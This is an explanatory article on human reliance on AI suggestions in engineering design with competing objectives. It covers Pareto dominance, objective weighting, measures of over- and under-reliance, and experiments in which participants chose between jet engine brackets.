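# How people follow or reject flawed AI suggestions in engineering decisions with several objectives

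## Choosing between designs when objectives compete

Engineers usually design a part to meet several objectives, which are quantities to make as small or as large as possible. For example, a bracket that supports a jet engine during handling should have low mass, because the aircraft carries it on every flight, and low deformation, meaning that it moves little under load. Removing metal makes the bracket lighter but, past some point, also makes it bend more. When no available design is best on every objective, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

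Engineers increasingly use software to help them choose between designs. Some programs generate candidate designs, some estimate how a candidate will perform without a full simulation (using a fast approximation called a surrogate model), and some search a large set of candidates and suggest one. *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025), which describes experiments with jet engine brackets, points out that the engineer usually keeps the final choice. A suggestion can therefore help or harm the design only if the engineer accepts it.

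Much of the research on how people treat advice from algorithms uses tasks with a known answer, such as predicting a student's later success or estimating a man's weight from a photograph. Design choices often have no known answer. To judge whether an engineer was wrong to follow a suggestion, researchers must first define what made the suggestion wrong, which is harder when objectives compete.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

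Five imaginary brackets can be written as pairs (mass, deformation), with lower numbers better on both: P1 (1, 8), P2 (4, 4), P3 (8, 1), Q1 (5, 5) and Q2 (6, 6). Some comparisons need no judgment. P2 is lighter than Q1 and bends less, so anyone who cares only about these two quantities has no reason to pick Q1 over P2. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so P2 dominates Q1. *Multiswarm comprehensive learning particle swarm optimization for solving multiobjective optimization problems* gives the same definition in symbols for objectives that should all be small: a design with values b dominates one with values a when bᵢ ≤ aᵢ for every objective i, and b ≠ a.

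In other comparisons, neither design dominates. P1 has far less mass than Q2 (1 against 6) but deforms more (8 against 6). Dominance is therefore what mathematicians call a partial ordering, meaning that it ranks some pairs but not others. Mass and deformation cannot simply be added to force a ranking, because one is measured in kilograms and the other in millimetres. *Multi-objective resistance-capacitance optimization algorithm* presents dominance as a way around this difficulty, because it compares designs one objective at a time instead of merging the objectives into a single score.

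The Pareto front is the set of designs that no other available design dominates. Here it consists of P1, P2 and P3, and from P1 to P3 mass increases while deformation decreases. Non-dominated sorting ranks the whole set by finding the Pareto front, removing it, and repeating the process on the remaining designs until none are left. In this example, the first pass removes P1, P2 and P3. Q1 dominates Q2, so Q1 forms the second front and Q2 the third.

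Srinivas and Deb (1994), in *Multiobjective Optimization Using Nondominated Sorting in Genetic Algorithms*, used this procedure inside a genetic algorithm, a search method that builds new candidates from the better ones in the previous round. They saw reason to look for the entire front because a design's suitability depends partly on the designer's choice. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, published a faster version called NSGA-II, which Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, count among the standard solvers. Here the sorting supplies good candidates, and a person chooses among them later.

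Declaring a winner between two particular designs is a further and less reliable step. P1 sits two fronts above Q2, although neither dominates the other. Q2 ranks low because of P2 and Q1. If those two were removed from the pool, Q2 would join P1 and P3 on the first front with its own mass and deformation unchanged. The ranking therefore favours P1 partly because of P2, even though P2 is of no use to an engineer who can choose only between P1 and Q2.

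### Weighting

To choose between P1 and Q2, a person needs a weighting, that is, a view on how much each objective counts in the decision. The simplest kind multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. If w is the weight on deformation and the two weights sum to 1, then

score = (1 − w) × mass + w × deformation,

and the lower score wins.

| Design | Mass | Deformation | Front | Score with equal weights | Score with 0.8 on deformation |
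|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| P2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| P3 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Q1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Q2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With equal weights, P1 beats Q2 by 4.5 to 6.0, where lower is better. An engineer who worries more about stiffness and puts a weight of 0.8 on deformation gets 6.6 for P1 and 6.0 for Q2, so Q2 wins. If w is the weight on deformation, the switch comes where 1 + 7w = 6, at w = 5/7, or about 0.71. A suggestion of P1 over Q2 is right only for engineers whose w is below that value, and measuring the brackets can't establish which w is correct.

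P2, however, beats Q2 whatever the weights, because it always scores 4.0 to Q2's 6.0 and lower is better. Q2 never has the lowest score of the five designs. P1 scores lowest when w is below 3/7, P3 when w is above 4/7, and P2 in between. The engineer who puts a weight of 0.8 on deformation would choose P3 if it were available, and prefers Q2 only because someone narrowed the choice to two designs.

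Equal weights are not quite neutral, because the result depends on the units. Suppose the deformations above are in millimetres and a colleague enters them in tenths of a millimetre. The brackets have not changed, but P1 now scores (1 + 80)/2 = 40.5 and Q2 scores (6 + 60)/2 = 33, so Q2 wins. "Equal" has a meaning only after people have agreed how much deformation should count the same as a given amount of mass, which is the question the weights were meant to answer.

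Non-dominated sorting does not depend on the choice of units, since multiplying every deformation by ten does not change their order. Nandy and colleagues describe the objectives in their sorting as equally weighted, which is fair in the sense that the procedure favours none of them, but the sorting can rank designs differently from an equally weighted score. For example, a sixth bracket at (0.5, 12) would be the lightest, so no other bracket would dominate it and it would be on the first front. Its score with equal weights would be 6.25, which is worse than that of Q2 on the third front.

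*Modeling and optimization of bakery production scheduling to minimize makespan* warns that the linear weights in a weighted sum rest on personal preference and strongly affect the solution. It also warns that they can lead an optimiser to a poor solution when the Pareto front is non-convex (roughly, when its middle bulges towards the worse values). If P2 in the example moves to (4.8, 4.8), no design dominates it, and it is the only one of the five that suits somebody who wants both numbers below 5. Yet P1 or P3 has a better weighted sum at every value of w, so no set of linear weights represents that reasonable preference.

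### Four ways a suggestion can be flawed

Nandy and colleagues distinguish incorrect models from models whose output does not match what users intend. A slightly finer division is useful because an engineer would need different methods to catch each kind of flaw.

The clearest flaw is suggesting a dominated option. Software that suggests Q1 when P2 is available is wrong however mass and deformation are weighted. Anyone who can see the mass and deformation of both brackets can spot the mistake, but someone who sees only Q1 and Q2 can't.

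A wrong figure for one objective is harder to notice. Suppose a surrogate model puts the deformation of Q1 at 2 when a physical test would give 5. The screen then shows Q1 as (5, 2), so P2 no longer appears to dominate it, and with equal weights Q1 scores 3.5 against 4.0 for P2. An engineer who reasons correctly from those numbers picks the worse bracket. Only an independent check of the figure, by hand calculation, a more detailed simulation or a test, would reveal the error.

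A suggestion can also rest on weights that the user does not share. Suppose the software suggests P1 over Q2 using equal weights, but the engineer would put 0.8 on deformation. A test would find no error, because the figures and arithmetic are correct. To notice the mismatch, the engineer has to know their own priorities and know or guess which ones went into the suggestion.

Last, the software may lack a requirement. P2 has the best equally weighted score in the set, but it might still collide with a fuel line. If the missing requirement is a hard limit that P2 violates, P2 must be rejected. If it is another objective, P2 may no longer dominate Q1, because dominance depends on which objectives are listed. For example, if P2 takes 9 hours to manufacture and Q1 takes 3, their values become (4, 4, 9) and (5, 5, 3), and neither dominates the other. The main protection against this flaw is the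 engineer's knowledge of the job, which may include things that nobody entered into the software.

An engineer who finds a suggestion odd may not be able to tell whether the software used a wrong figure or weighted the objectives differently than the engineer would, and the sensible response depends on which it is.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting an incorrect suggestion, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use these definitions in a review of 22 experimental studies, 20 of which had novice participants and seven of which used a simulated AI. They distinguish reliance, a behavior, from trust, an attitude. For example, somebody may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Appropriate reliance, in their account, requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice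 and act on the difference. A person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will get good results without meeting that standard.

An engineer who picks the design the software suggested might have picked it anyway, so agreement alone is weak evidence that the suggestion influenced the choice. Researchers therefore need a no-advice baseline, which measures how well similar people do the task without any suggestion.

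Both definitions depend on the words "right" and "wrong", but which design is right can depend on how an engineer weights the objectives. An experimenter can define the terms by ranking the designs with non-dominated sorting. A suggestion is then correct if it is for the better-ranked design, incorrect if it is for the worse-ranked design, and equivalent if the two designs rank equally. These labels are technical and may not match an engineer's preferences. P1 and P2 count as equivalent, but an engineer who gives deformation a weight of 0.8 would strongly prefer P2 (4.0 against 6.6).

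Suppose the same engineer rejects the "correct" suggestion of P1 over Q2. The experimenter records under-reliance, even though the engineer chose the design that better serves their own priorities. Whether that record is fair depends on whose priorities the decision was supposed to serve. If a customer had set equal weights in advance and told the engineer so, the engineer did get it wrong. If nobody had set any weights, the record shows only that the engineer and the experimenter disagree. But if mass and deformation are all that matter, accepting a suggestion of Q1 when P2 is available is over-reliance no matter whose priorities are used.

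### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Over-reliance and under-reliance depend on whether the advice was good. Psychologists have also studied whether people treat advice differently depending on its source. Algorithm aversion is giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation is giving it more.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularized that term and reported five studies with 2,367 participants in total. The algorithm was a real statistical model that the researchers had built from past data. Participants forecast how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by departing airline passengers, and chose whether to stake their bonus pay on the model's forecasts or on a human's (their own in four of the studies, another participant's in one). The model was the better choice in every study. The human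 forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Even so, participants who had seen the model forecast, and err, chose it less often than participants who had not. Those who saw both the model and the human perform were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. Confidence in the model fell after people saw its errors, while confidence in the human forecasts mostly held. In the student task, the choice covered all ten paid forecasts at once, so those studies measured whether people adopt a model as a whole, not whether they can identify its individual bad suggestions.

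Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency among people who had seen no errors. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. The advice was the average of earlier participants' guesses, but some participants were told that an algorithm had computed it and others that it came from people. Those told it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice, on average, and the others 30%. The true weight was 164 pounds, so even the first group relied on the advice too little. In a later experiment with 403 participants, 88% preferred a statistical model's estimate to another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own. Seventy US national security professionals, however, discounted advice heavily whatever its source,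 and when it was labeled as an algorithm's, they forecast less accurately than lay people did. This may be the paper's most relevant result for engineers, who are also experts, though the task was forecasting.

The two papers conflict less than the names suggest. As Logg and colleagues note, participants in the earlier studies who had not yet seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, later pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants and found appreciation (d = 0.27, where d is a difference in standard deviations) when people saw the AI as more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal touch, and aversion (d = −0.50) otherwise. Appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, so what people say about AI may not predict what they do with it. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a mild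 average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21) and argued that such resistance is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* illustrates the pattern with sales forecasts, where people tend to favour AI, and film recommendations, where they are reluctant to rely on it even though it does as well as people. A design suggestion could resemble either. Choosing P2 over Q2 requires reading two numbers correctly, much like a forecast, but choosing P1 over Q2 depends on how the engineer weighs the objectives. Engineers may resent software deciding that for them as much as they would resent being told which film to like. This is a guess based on other fields and needs testing on engineers.

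## When following imperfect advice is the right choice

To judge whether an engineer follows software's advice too often or too rarely, researchers need to know how often an ideal user would follow it. That depends on how likely the engineer and the software each are to be right about that particular decision. The simplest case has two designs, an agreed right answer, and an engineer who forms an opinion before seeing the suggestion.

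### When to switch

Suppose the engineer picks the right design with probability h and the AI does so with probability a. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely. If both pick the same design, the engineer has nothing to reconsider. If they disagree, either the AI is right and the engineer wrong, which happens with probability a(1 − h), or the reverse, with probability h(1 − a). On a disagreement, the AI is therefore right with probability

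p = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

The probability p is above one half exactly when a is greater than h. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the engineer should switch whenever the AI is more likely than the engineer to be right on that decision. With a = 0.71 and h = 0.76, p is 0.44, so the engineer should keep the first answer. If h is 0.60 instead, p is 0.62, and the engineer should switch.

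An engineer's accuracy usually varies between decisions. Suppose an engineer is right 92% of the time on the easier half of decisions and 60% on the harder half, or 76% overall, while the AI is right 71% of the time on both halves. If the engineer always follows the AI, accuracy falls to 71%. If the engineer follows it only on the harder half, accuracy rises to about 82%. So an AI that is less accurate than the engineer overall can still help, provided the engineer can tell which decisions are hard.

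On the hard half, even this engineer abandons a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 17% of decisions (0.60 × 0.29), which counts as over-reliance. They also under-rely on the easy half, rejecting a right suggestion in about 6% of decisions. Yet the engineer could not have done better with what they knew. For this reason, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information people have when they decide.

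The rule requires an estimate of h for each decision, and people often misjudge their own accuracy. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated h for them. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI trained on past cases. The researchers approximated each participant's decision rules, applied them to similar cases with known answers, and used the resulting accuracy as h. In an experiment with 293 people, interfaces that used both h and the AI's confidence led to more appropriate reliance than interfaces that used only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong. An engineering team could use this method only if it agreed on which of its past designs were the right choices.

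The AI's accuracy can vary too. Suppose an engineer is right 76% of the time on every kind of decision. An AI that is right 71% of the time on every kind adds nothing. Another AI might be right 90% of the time on the half of decisions where it shows high confidence and 50% on the rest. Its overall accuracy is only 70%, but the engineer can reach 83% by following it only when its confidence is high. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives the general result that people may do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

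### What a following rate can show

The following rate is easy to measure and easy to misread. Someone who ignores the AI completely still ends up with its choice whenever both are right or both are wrong, so their following rate is

ah + (1 − a)(1 − h).

With a = 0.8 and h = 0.7, the following rate is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 when the AI has no influence on the engineer. A low rate does not prove aversion. An engineer with h = 0.9 is right to ignore an AI with a = 0.6, and doing so gives a following rate of 58%.

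Splitting the follow rate into correct and incorrect suggestions does not remove the problem. The person with h = 0.7 "follows" 70% of correct suggestions and 30% of incorrect ones without seeing any of them. Measuring how much of that 30% is the person's own error requires a no-advice baseline. Suppose the baseline agreement is 62%, a similar group that sees the suggestions follows 70% of them overall, and nobody abandons a design that the AI also chose. The extra 8 percentage points must come from the 38% of decisions where the person and the AI would have disagreed, so people switched to the AI's choice in about a fifth of those decisions.

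Following the AI more often isn't necessarily better either. This AI's suggestions are right 80% of the time, so someone who followed all of them would be right just as often. Someone who could perfectly tell right suggestions from wrong ones would follow only 80% of them and always be right.

Equivalent suggestions, where the two designs rank equally, have a simpler baseline. If the experimenter picks the suggested design at random, a person who ignores the suggestion will choose that design half the time, however they weight the objectives. Any consistent excess over 50% measures the suggestion's influence.

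### Measures that use a first answer

Researchers can observe switching directly by asking for an answer before showing the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. The switch fraction is the share of all decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Like the following rate, it doesn't measure whether the change improved the answer.

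Comparing the first answer with the advice gives four outcomes, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

| First answer | Advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |

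The table is summarized by two ratios: relative AI reliance, the share of cases in the top row where the person switches, and relative self-reliance, the share in the bottom row where the person does not. The scheme leaves out cases where the first answer and the advice agree because, as von Felten and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or thought the same. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 studies, counts every final choice that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, including mistakes people had already made on their own.

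Both ratios would ideally equal 1, but that may not be achievable. The engineer who switches only on the hard half is following the best available policy, yet has a relative AI reliance of 0.83 and a relative self-reliance of 0.61. A ratio below 1 can therefore reflect the difficulty of the decisions as well as poor use of the advice.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight on advice:

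(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If an engineer expects a bracket to deform by 4 mm, sees an estimate of 6 mm and settles on 5 mm, the engineer has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This is also the best weight if the two estimates are unbiased, equally accurate and have independent errors. Logg and colleagues used this measure in their experiment on guessing a man's weight. It suits estimates of a single objective better than choices between designs, because an engineer choosing between two brackets can't settle on a point halfway between them.

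### Sensitivity and bias

Somebody may accept many wrong suggestions because they can't recognize them or because they accept almost everything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Let H be the share of correct suggestions that a person accepts (hits) and F the share of incorrect suggestions that they accept (false alarms). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero when a person accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often, and grows with discrimination. Bias, c, is negative for people who lean towards accepting and positive for people who lean towards rejecting.

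An engineer who accepts 84% of correct suggestions and 50% of incorrect ones has the same d′, about 1, as an engineer who accepts 50% of correct suggestions and 16% of incorrect ones. But c is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. If half the suggestions are correct, both engineers choose the right design 67% of the time. If 80% are correct, the first is right 77% of the time and the second 57%.

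*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that participants reached similar accuracy with every interface, but those who received recommendations acted on less evidence. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets from fields such as medical diagnosis and misinformation detection, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. None of the datasets involved design. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people's own judgment, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. If these averages are treated as one person's rates, d′ is about 0.4 and c is about 0.6, which means weak discrimination between right and wrong advice and a strong tendency for people to keep their own answer. Always switching to the AI's answer would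 have made people right in about 62% of the disagreements, compared with the roughly 52% they achieved. Berger and colleagues also conclude that people discriminated poorly and relied on the AI too little.

The meaning of d′ depends on which decisions it is calculated from. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* uses final choices between an advised plan and an alternative, whether or not the person would have chosen the advised plan anyway. Someone with h = 0.7 who never looks at the advice then has H = 0.7, F = 0.3 and a d′ of about 1.05, which reflects their skill at the task, not how they judge advice. Using only the cases where the person and the advice disagree avoids this, but requires the person to give an answer before seeing the advice.

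A smaller problem is that z is infinite for rates of exactly 0 or 1. The usual correction replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of suggestions of that type (correct or incorrect). With 80 correct and 20 incorrect suggestions, a person who accepts all 100 then gets a d′ of about 0.5, even though they didn't distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

### Cost under the user's own weighting

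All these measures require a fixed correct answer, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly applied them to classification tasks that have one. When objectives compete, weighting them differently can reverse the assessment of both a single decision and a person's whole record.

Suppose software picks the better of two designs 90% of the time by the experimenter's ranking, but the engineer's own weighting reverses that ranking in 30% of pairs. By the engineer's priorities, the software is right only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Suppose also that the engineer correctly identifies the design that best fits their priorities 75% of the time, and that all these events are independent. When the two disagree, the software is right 86% of the time by the experimenter's ranking but only 39% of the time by the engineer's. An engineer who never switches to the software's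 choice would therefore look strongly averse to algorithms in the experimenter's data, even though not switching serves their own priorities better.

A better measure for such decisions is lost utility, which is the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one, both under the user's own weighting. In the five-bracket example, where lower weighted scores are better, a user who follows a suggestion of Q1 over P2 loses 1 point at every weighting. For a suggestion of P1 over Q2, the loss is zero with equal weights, 0.6 points with a weight of 0.8 on deformation, and 2 points if only deformation counts. Near a deformation weight of 0.71, where the two designs tie, the loss is almost zero for either choice, but a right-or-wrong score would count the same choice as a success just to one side of that weight and a failure just to the other.

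Whether to follow a suggestion also depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 40% chance that the customer weights mass and deformation equally, and a 60% chance that the customer gives deformation a weight of 0.8. P1 is then probably a worse choice than Q2. But P1 beats Q2 by 1.5 points in the first case and loses by only 0.6 in the second, so its expected score is better (5.76 against 6.0, where lower is better). The engineer should therefore follow a suggestion of P1 even though it is probably wrong.

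To measure this loss, researchers have to find out how the user weights the objectives or assign the weights themselves. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) assigned them in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. In their first experiment, 73 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could spot it, and the screen showed the importance of each as a percentage, such as 80, 10 and 10. A simulated recommender advised the wrong vehicle on 20% of missions because it missed or miscalculated something in the environment, such as rain. Using the same stated percentages for everyone made it clear which advice was wrong, but it means the experiment can't show what people do when advice conflicts with priorities they actually hold.

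Stated preferences can be unreliable, because people may not know their weights precisely and a weighted sum may not describe what they want. Losses are also hard to compare between people, because a point is not worth the same to every engineer. One way to put everyone on the same scale is to divide each loss by the gap between the best and worst options, but that gap has to come from a wider set of designs than the two being compared. With only two options, every mistake is a 100% loss, so the score again shows only whether the choice was right or wrong.

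### Benchmarks based on a rational decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each answer is right in such cases and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. They define reliance as how often a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own first answer. Over-reliance means doing so more often than the ideal decision-maker would across a series of decisions, so a single acceptance that turns out badly is not enough to show it.

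The framework uses four quantities: R₀, the payoff from always using the better of the two sources; R, the ideal decision-maker's payoff; B, the person's actual payoff; and Rᵐ, the best payoff possible for somebody who takes the AI's answer as often as that person does. The person's shortfall then has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀).

In the example where half the decisions are easy and half are hard, R₀ is 0.76 and R is 0.815. The ideal engineer switches in 59% of disagreements, and only on hard decisions.

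| | Never switches | Switches in a random 59% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy (B) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Best accuracy at that level of reliance (Rᵐ) | 0.76 | 0.815 |
| Reliance loss | 1 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1.5 |

The engineer who switches at random relies on the AI exactly as often as the ideal engineer does, but would be slightly more accurate ignoring it (0.76 instead of 0.73). To reach 0.815, they need a way to recognize the hard decisions.

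Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier experiments. In the first, from 2021, Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help people answer law school admission questions because the explanations made them over-rely on an AI about as accurate as they were. The reanalysis confirmed that people took the AI's answers too often, but this did little harm. Most of the loss came from taking its answers on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing that people with AI outperform the AI alone. In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest with an algorithm's help, people who answered before seeing the prediction had lower reliance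 loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer, which many of the measures above require, may therefore change the behavior researchers want to measure.

The payoff in this framework need not be accuracy, so researchers could use utility under each participant's weighting of the objectives. A more serious limit for design work is that the ideal decision-maker can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's, while an engineer who dislikes both can look for a third design. The main estimates also treat the observed data as the full truth about when each source is right. This overstates what anyone could achieve, although a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers related measures of how much a piece of information could improve decisions,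 both across all cases and in a single one, which could help researchers find the suggestions that people waste.

### Shared errors and unequal costs

The switching rule assumed independent errors, but an engineer and a program that read the same faulty deformation figure are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose the AI is right 71% of the time (a = 0.71) and the engineer 60% (h = 0.60). With independent errors, both are right 43% of the time, and when they agree they are right 79% of the time. If shared information raises the share of decisions where both are right to 55%, they are right 70% of the time when they agree, slightly below the AI's average. Disagreements become rarer, and the AI is right in 76% of them instead of 62%. The engineer should still switch when they disagree, because a is still greater than h, but should treat agreement as much weaker evidence that the decision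 is right.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use a medical example to show how much a second opinion adds when it is independent of the first. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which rises to 83.1% if the other independently flags the patient too. If both flags come from the same X-ray, the second adds little. People who overlook this count the same evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect.

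Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model people who weigh the strength of the evidence on each side. Suppose a person would be right 84.1% of the time alone, and the AI is right 76% of the time using only evidence the person already has. The AI's advice then deserves no weight. A person who mistakes its evidence for new evidence is right 82.9% of the time if they give it full weight and 83.7% if they give it half weight. Some distrust can therefore reduce the accuracy lost by people who don't notice the overlap.

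Distrusting AI can also reduce accuracy. Kong and colleagues also fitted their model to ChatBench, a 2025 dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with one of two real language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The researchers estimate that correcting this underweighting would add about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

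Unequal costs change the switching rule itself. If following a wrong suggestion costs C₁ and rejecting a right one costs C₂, the engineer should switch only when

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂).

When both mistakes are equally bad, this gives the earlier threshold of one half. Suppose the software suggests the lighter of two brackets. Wrongly accepting the suggestion would lead to a cracked bracket, while wrongly rejecting it would only add mass. If the crack is twice as bad as the extra mass, the threshold is 0.67, and the engineer with p = 0.62 should keep the heavier bracket even though the AI is probably right. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) makes the same point in signal detection terms: the best response criterion depends on how good or bad each outcome is. A researcher who scores both mistakes equally would record this engineer's caution as under-reliance.

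## The jet engine bracket experiments

Two experiments by Nandy and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how people treat flawed suggestions when design objectives compete. The 90 participants, who all had some engineering training, chose between two jet engine brackets at a time while a simulated AI suggested one of them. Experiment 1, in August 2021, had 33 participants and two objectives, mass and deformation. Experiment 2, in November 2023, had 57 participants and added a third objective, manufacturing time. About half of these participants also saw an example meant to explain each suggestion.

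Nandy and Goucher-Lambert first reported Experiment 1 in *How does machine advice influence design choice?*, which won a best paper award at a design conference in Glasgow in July 2022, according to Nandy's website. That paper and the 2025 one describe the same 33 people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The 2025 paper concludes that participants used the suggestions too little when one bracket was better, and too much when there were two objectives and the brackets were equally good. The first claim doesn't follow from the numbers, although it may still be true. The second has better support but is based on only nine pairs of brackets.

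### Brackets, choices and suggestions

The brackets came from a public contest in which General Electric asked engineers to redesign a real bracket, trading weight against strength. Whalen, Beyene and Mueller later published 381 of the entries as *SimJEB* (2021), a collection of cleaned and simulated designs. For each design, Nandy and colleagues took the mass and the largest deformation under any of the contest's four load conditions, and used 3D printing software to estimate the manufacturing time.

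They then ranked all 381 designs by non-dominated sorting, which removes one Pareto front after another. Sorting by mass and deformation gave 21 fronts, the largest with 38 designs. Adding manufacturing time as a third objective reduced this to 11 fronts, the largest with 88 designs. Each extra objective is another way for one design to be better than another, so fewer designs dominate each other and more share a front.

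Participants saw two brackets side by side as rotatable 3D models. They also saw how each bracket deformed under its worst load, a graph of its values on every objective, and the AI's suggestion. The instructions asked them to weigh the requirements against each other and warned that the suggestions "may not always be right". Nobody told them how much each requirement should count.

The researchers derived the suggestions from the ranking, not from a real AI, and made some of them wrong on purpose. For correct and incorrect suggestions, the two brackets were at least four fronts apart. For equivalent suggestions, both brackets were on the same front, and the researchers picked one arbitrarily.

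Each participant made 30 choices. The model was right in 71% of the trials where one bracket ranked higher and wrong in 20% of all trials, which implies 15 correct suggestions, 6 incorrect ones and 9 trials where neither bracket ranked higher. The researchers kept the accuracy fairly high because, in an earlier experiment, engineering designers quickly lost confidence in an AI that was right 20% of the time but not in one that was right 80% of the time. Before the main task, participants did four practice trials, three of them with correct suggestions, and learned how many they had got right but not which ones.

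Participants could catch the incorrect suggestions by checking them against the graphs, which showed the researchers' actual values for both brackets. Nandy and colleagues note that the errors of real data-driven models may be subtler than suggesting the wrong design. For example, if a surrogate model underestimated deformation, the graph would show a false value. These experiments don't show how participants would have handled that.

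All 90 participants had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics. Most were students, and only five described themselves as working professionals. Participants received $10, at a rate of $20 an hour, so the whole session probably took about half an hour. The researchers acknowledge that engineers usually spend longer on such decisions and know more about the job.

### Results when one bracket ranked higher

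All figures in this table are medians across participants. The first row shows how often participants followed the AI's suggestions, excluding trials with equivalent suggestions because neither choice was wrong in them.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, no explanation | Experiment 2, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following rate, correct and incorrect suggestions | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Accuracy, all these trials | 76% | 76% | 75% |
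| Accuracy with correct suggestions | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with incorrect suggestions | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Following rate, equivalent suggestions | 78% | 45% | 44% |
| Participants' estimate of the model's accuracy | 70% | 70% | 60% |

Nandy and colleagues concluded that participants had underused the model's suggestions, because they followed them 57% and 62% of the time, both significantly below the model's accuracy of 71%. Some participants also wrote in the survey that they had not used the suggestions. In Experiment 1, participants were right more often when the suggestion was incorrect (83%) than when it was correct (73%; p = 0.02), so they may have found it easier to reject bad advice than to accept good advice. The researchers saw a parallel with algorithm aversion and with the study by Logg and colleagues, in which experts lost accuracy by discounting advice.

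The gap between 83% and 73% is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the individual trials, accounting for differences in the difficulty of pairs and the ability of participants. In that analysis, accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the suggestion was correct. A second model predicted whether participants would choose the suggested bracket. The paper's text does not convert this model's published coefficients into probabilities, but doing so gives about an 83% chance of following a correct suggestion and a 19% chance of following an incorrect one. These estimates are for a typical participant and pair at the start of the session, with the suggestion on the right. Accuracy would then be 83% with a correct suggestion and 81% with an incorrect one.

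The medians for incorrect suggestions are also coarse, because each participant had six such trials and one more right answer raises a score by 17 percentage points. The medians of 67% and 83% in Experiment 2 therefore represent four and five right answers out of six. Neither group's accuracy in Experiment 2 differed significantly between correct and incorrect suggestions.

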